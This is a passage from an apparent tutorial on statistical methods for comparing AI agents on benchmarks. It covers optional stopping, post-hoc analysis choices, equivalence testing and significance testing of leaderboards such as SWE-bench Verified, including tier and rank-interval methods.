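Using a posterior probability to decide when to stop doesn't keep the false-positive rate at 5 percent. With a flat prior and normally distributed data, stopping when the posterior probability of a saving exceeds 95 percent is the same as stopping when the one-sided p-value falls below 0.05, so identical systems produce false alarms just as often under either rule. Some Bayesians deny that looking early does any harm. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that the stopping rule doesn't matter because a posterior distribution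 depends only on the prior and the data. The stopping rule indeed doesn't change the posterior, but it does change the false-positive rate.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Trying several analyses of the same runs and keeping the best one also raises the false-positive rate. If systems A and B are identical and have five runs each, a one-sided rank test of whether B costs less has a false-positive rate of 12/252, or 4.8 percent. If the researcher responds to every non-significant result by dropping B's most expensive run as an outlier and testing again, nine more of the 252 possible ways to divide the ranks between the systems become significant, and the rate rises to 21/252, or 8.3 percent. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* gives the same warning about adding, dropping or swapping cases and then retesting.

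Choosing the test or the denominator after seeing the results has the same effect. In the five-against-five cost example, the saving is significant under Welch's test but not under the two-sided rank test. A different denominator can also move a pooled p-value across the significance threshold. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) warns that choosing which systems to compare after looking at their scores invalidates the p-values.

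The researcher's written plan should therefore also specify the outlier rule and the denominator, perhaps after trials on pilot data. If the researcher made a choice after writing the plan, a permutation test can sometimes account for it by applying the same rule to every arrangement, as in the count of 21. Otherwise, the paper should report both the planned analysis and the new one, and the researcher should use fresh runs to test any finding that depends on the new analysis.

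### Non-significant does not mean equal

On the cheap setting task in the first section, System B's mean cost was 4 cents below A's 24 cents, and the rank test gave p = 0.20. Welch's 95 percent interval runs from B costing 9 cents more than A to B costing 17 cents less. Calling the two costs "the same" would be wrong, because the data are also consistent with B costing a third more than A, or less than half as much.

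No test can show that a difference is exactly zero. An *equivalence test* can show that it is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends two one-sided tests with a margin $m$ set in advance. One tests whether the difference $\Delta$ is above $-m$ and the other whether it is below $m$:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge m \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < m$$

If both one-sided tests are significant at the 5 percent level, the researcher can claim equivalence within the margin $m$. In practice, the researcher checks that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. A non-inferiority test uses only one of these limits.

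Showing that two systems are equivalent takes many runs. If costs on one task have a standard deviation of 30 percent of the mean, five runs per system typically give a 90 percent confidence interval of about ±35 percent for the difference in mean cost. Even if the observed means were identical, the runs would support equivalence only with a margin wider than 35 percent. Showing that two equal systems differ by less than 10 percent, with 80 percent power, takes about 155 runs of each.

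### What happens when leaderboards are tested properly

Dong and colleagues applied these corrections to public leaderboards in a re-analysis of released runs. The top ten agents on a leaderboard form 45 pairs. On both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, no pair differed significantly after a Holm correction.

On SWE-bench Verified, their test could detect a difference of about 6.3 percentage points with 80 percent power. But the top ten agents spanned only 3.6 points, so the test would usually miss a real difference of 2 or 3 points. The result shows that the benchmark can't rank these agents, but they may still differ in ability.

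The benchmark's errors may be larger than the gaps between agents. Stricter tests rejected 17.7 percent of the fixes that the benchmark had accepted from the median agent. Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the top 30 agents could not be distinguished from the leader before these verdicts were corrected, and only five afterward. Adding more tasks of the same quality would not have removed these errors.

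*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from one run per agent, using McNemar's exact test. Among the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, even without correction. Of all 435 pairs, 194 differed significantly before correction and 41 after Holm correction. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and where the agents varied much more in ability, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

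Their two leading agents each solved 396 of 500 tasks, including 18 that the other did not. The standard error of the difference is √36/500, or 1.2 points, so the 90 percent interval is about ±2 points. The agents would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points set in advance for this pair, but would fail with a margin of 1 point, despite their identical scores. Someone who picked the pair because it was tied could not use this calculation unchanged.

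Another analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 compared all 325 pairs among 26 agents, resampling tasks and controlling the false discovery rate. It described 23 percent of the pairs as "statistically equivalent", but it set no equivalence margin, so this means only that those pairs did not differ significantly. The significant differences in the other 77 percent do not contradict Dong and colleagues, because most of the 325 pairs compared agents far apart in the ranking. Of the 25 pairs of neighbouring agents, 24 showed no significant difference.

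### Tiers instead of ranks

A leaderboard can group agents into *tiers* when the differences between neighbouring agents aren't significant. Dong and colleagues start with the highest-scoring agent and work down the ranking. An agent that is significantly worse than the current tier's leader starts a new tier and becomes its leader.

The leading agent has the best of several noisy scores, so luck partly determines which agent leads. To allow for this, Dong and colleagues shuffle the agents' labels within each task many times, each time recording the largest difference between any two agents in standard errors. They count a difference as real only if it stands out against these chance differences. In simulations with ten equally good agents, the method created a false tier 3 to 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 24 percent for a Holm correction that covered only the comparisons with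 the leaders.

By this method, the top ten form one tier on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and two tiers on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified. The number of tiers depends on the rule. Liu and colleagues found three tiers among their top 30 without correcting for multiple comparisons, and two with the Holm correction.

Tiers can mislead at their edges, because two agents in different tiers may not differ significantly. Suppose three agents score 80, 77 and 74 percent, and only gaps above 5 points are significant. The first two share a tier. The third starts a new one because it is 6 points below the first, even though it is only 3 points below the second, the same gap as between the first two.

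*Rank intervals* avoid these artificial boundaries. An agent's best possible rank is one more than the number of agents significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number significantly worse. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses Holm corrections to build such intervals for models. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the scores, are not a safe substitute. In the paper's simulations, they contained the true ranks only 66 percent of the time when some models were tied.

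A buyer who wants the cheapest agent in the top tier still needs a non-inferiority test, because sharing a tier doesn't show that the agent solves as many tasks as the others. The savings can be large, since the median cost per run differed by a factor of 5.5 among four tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0.
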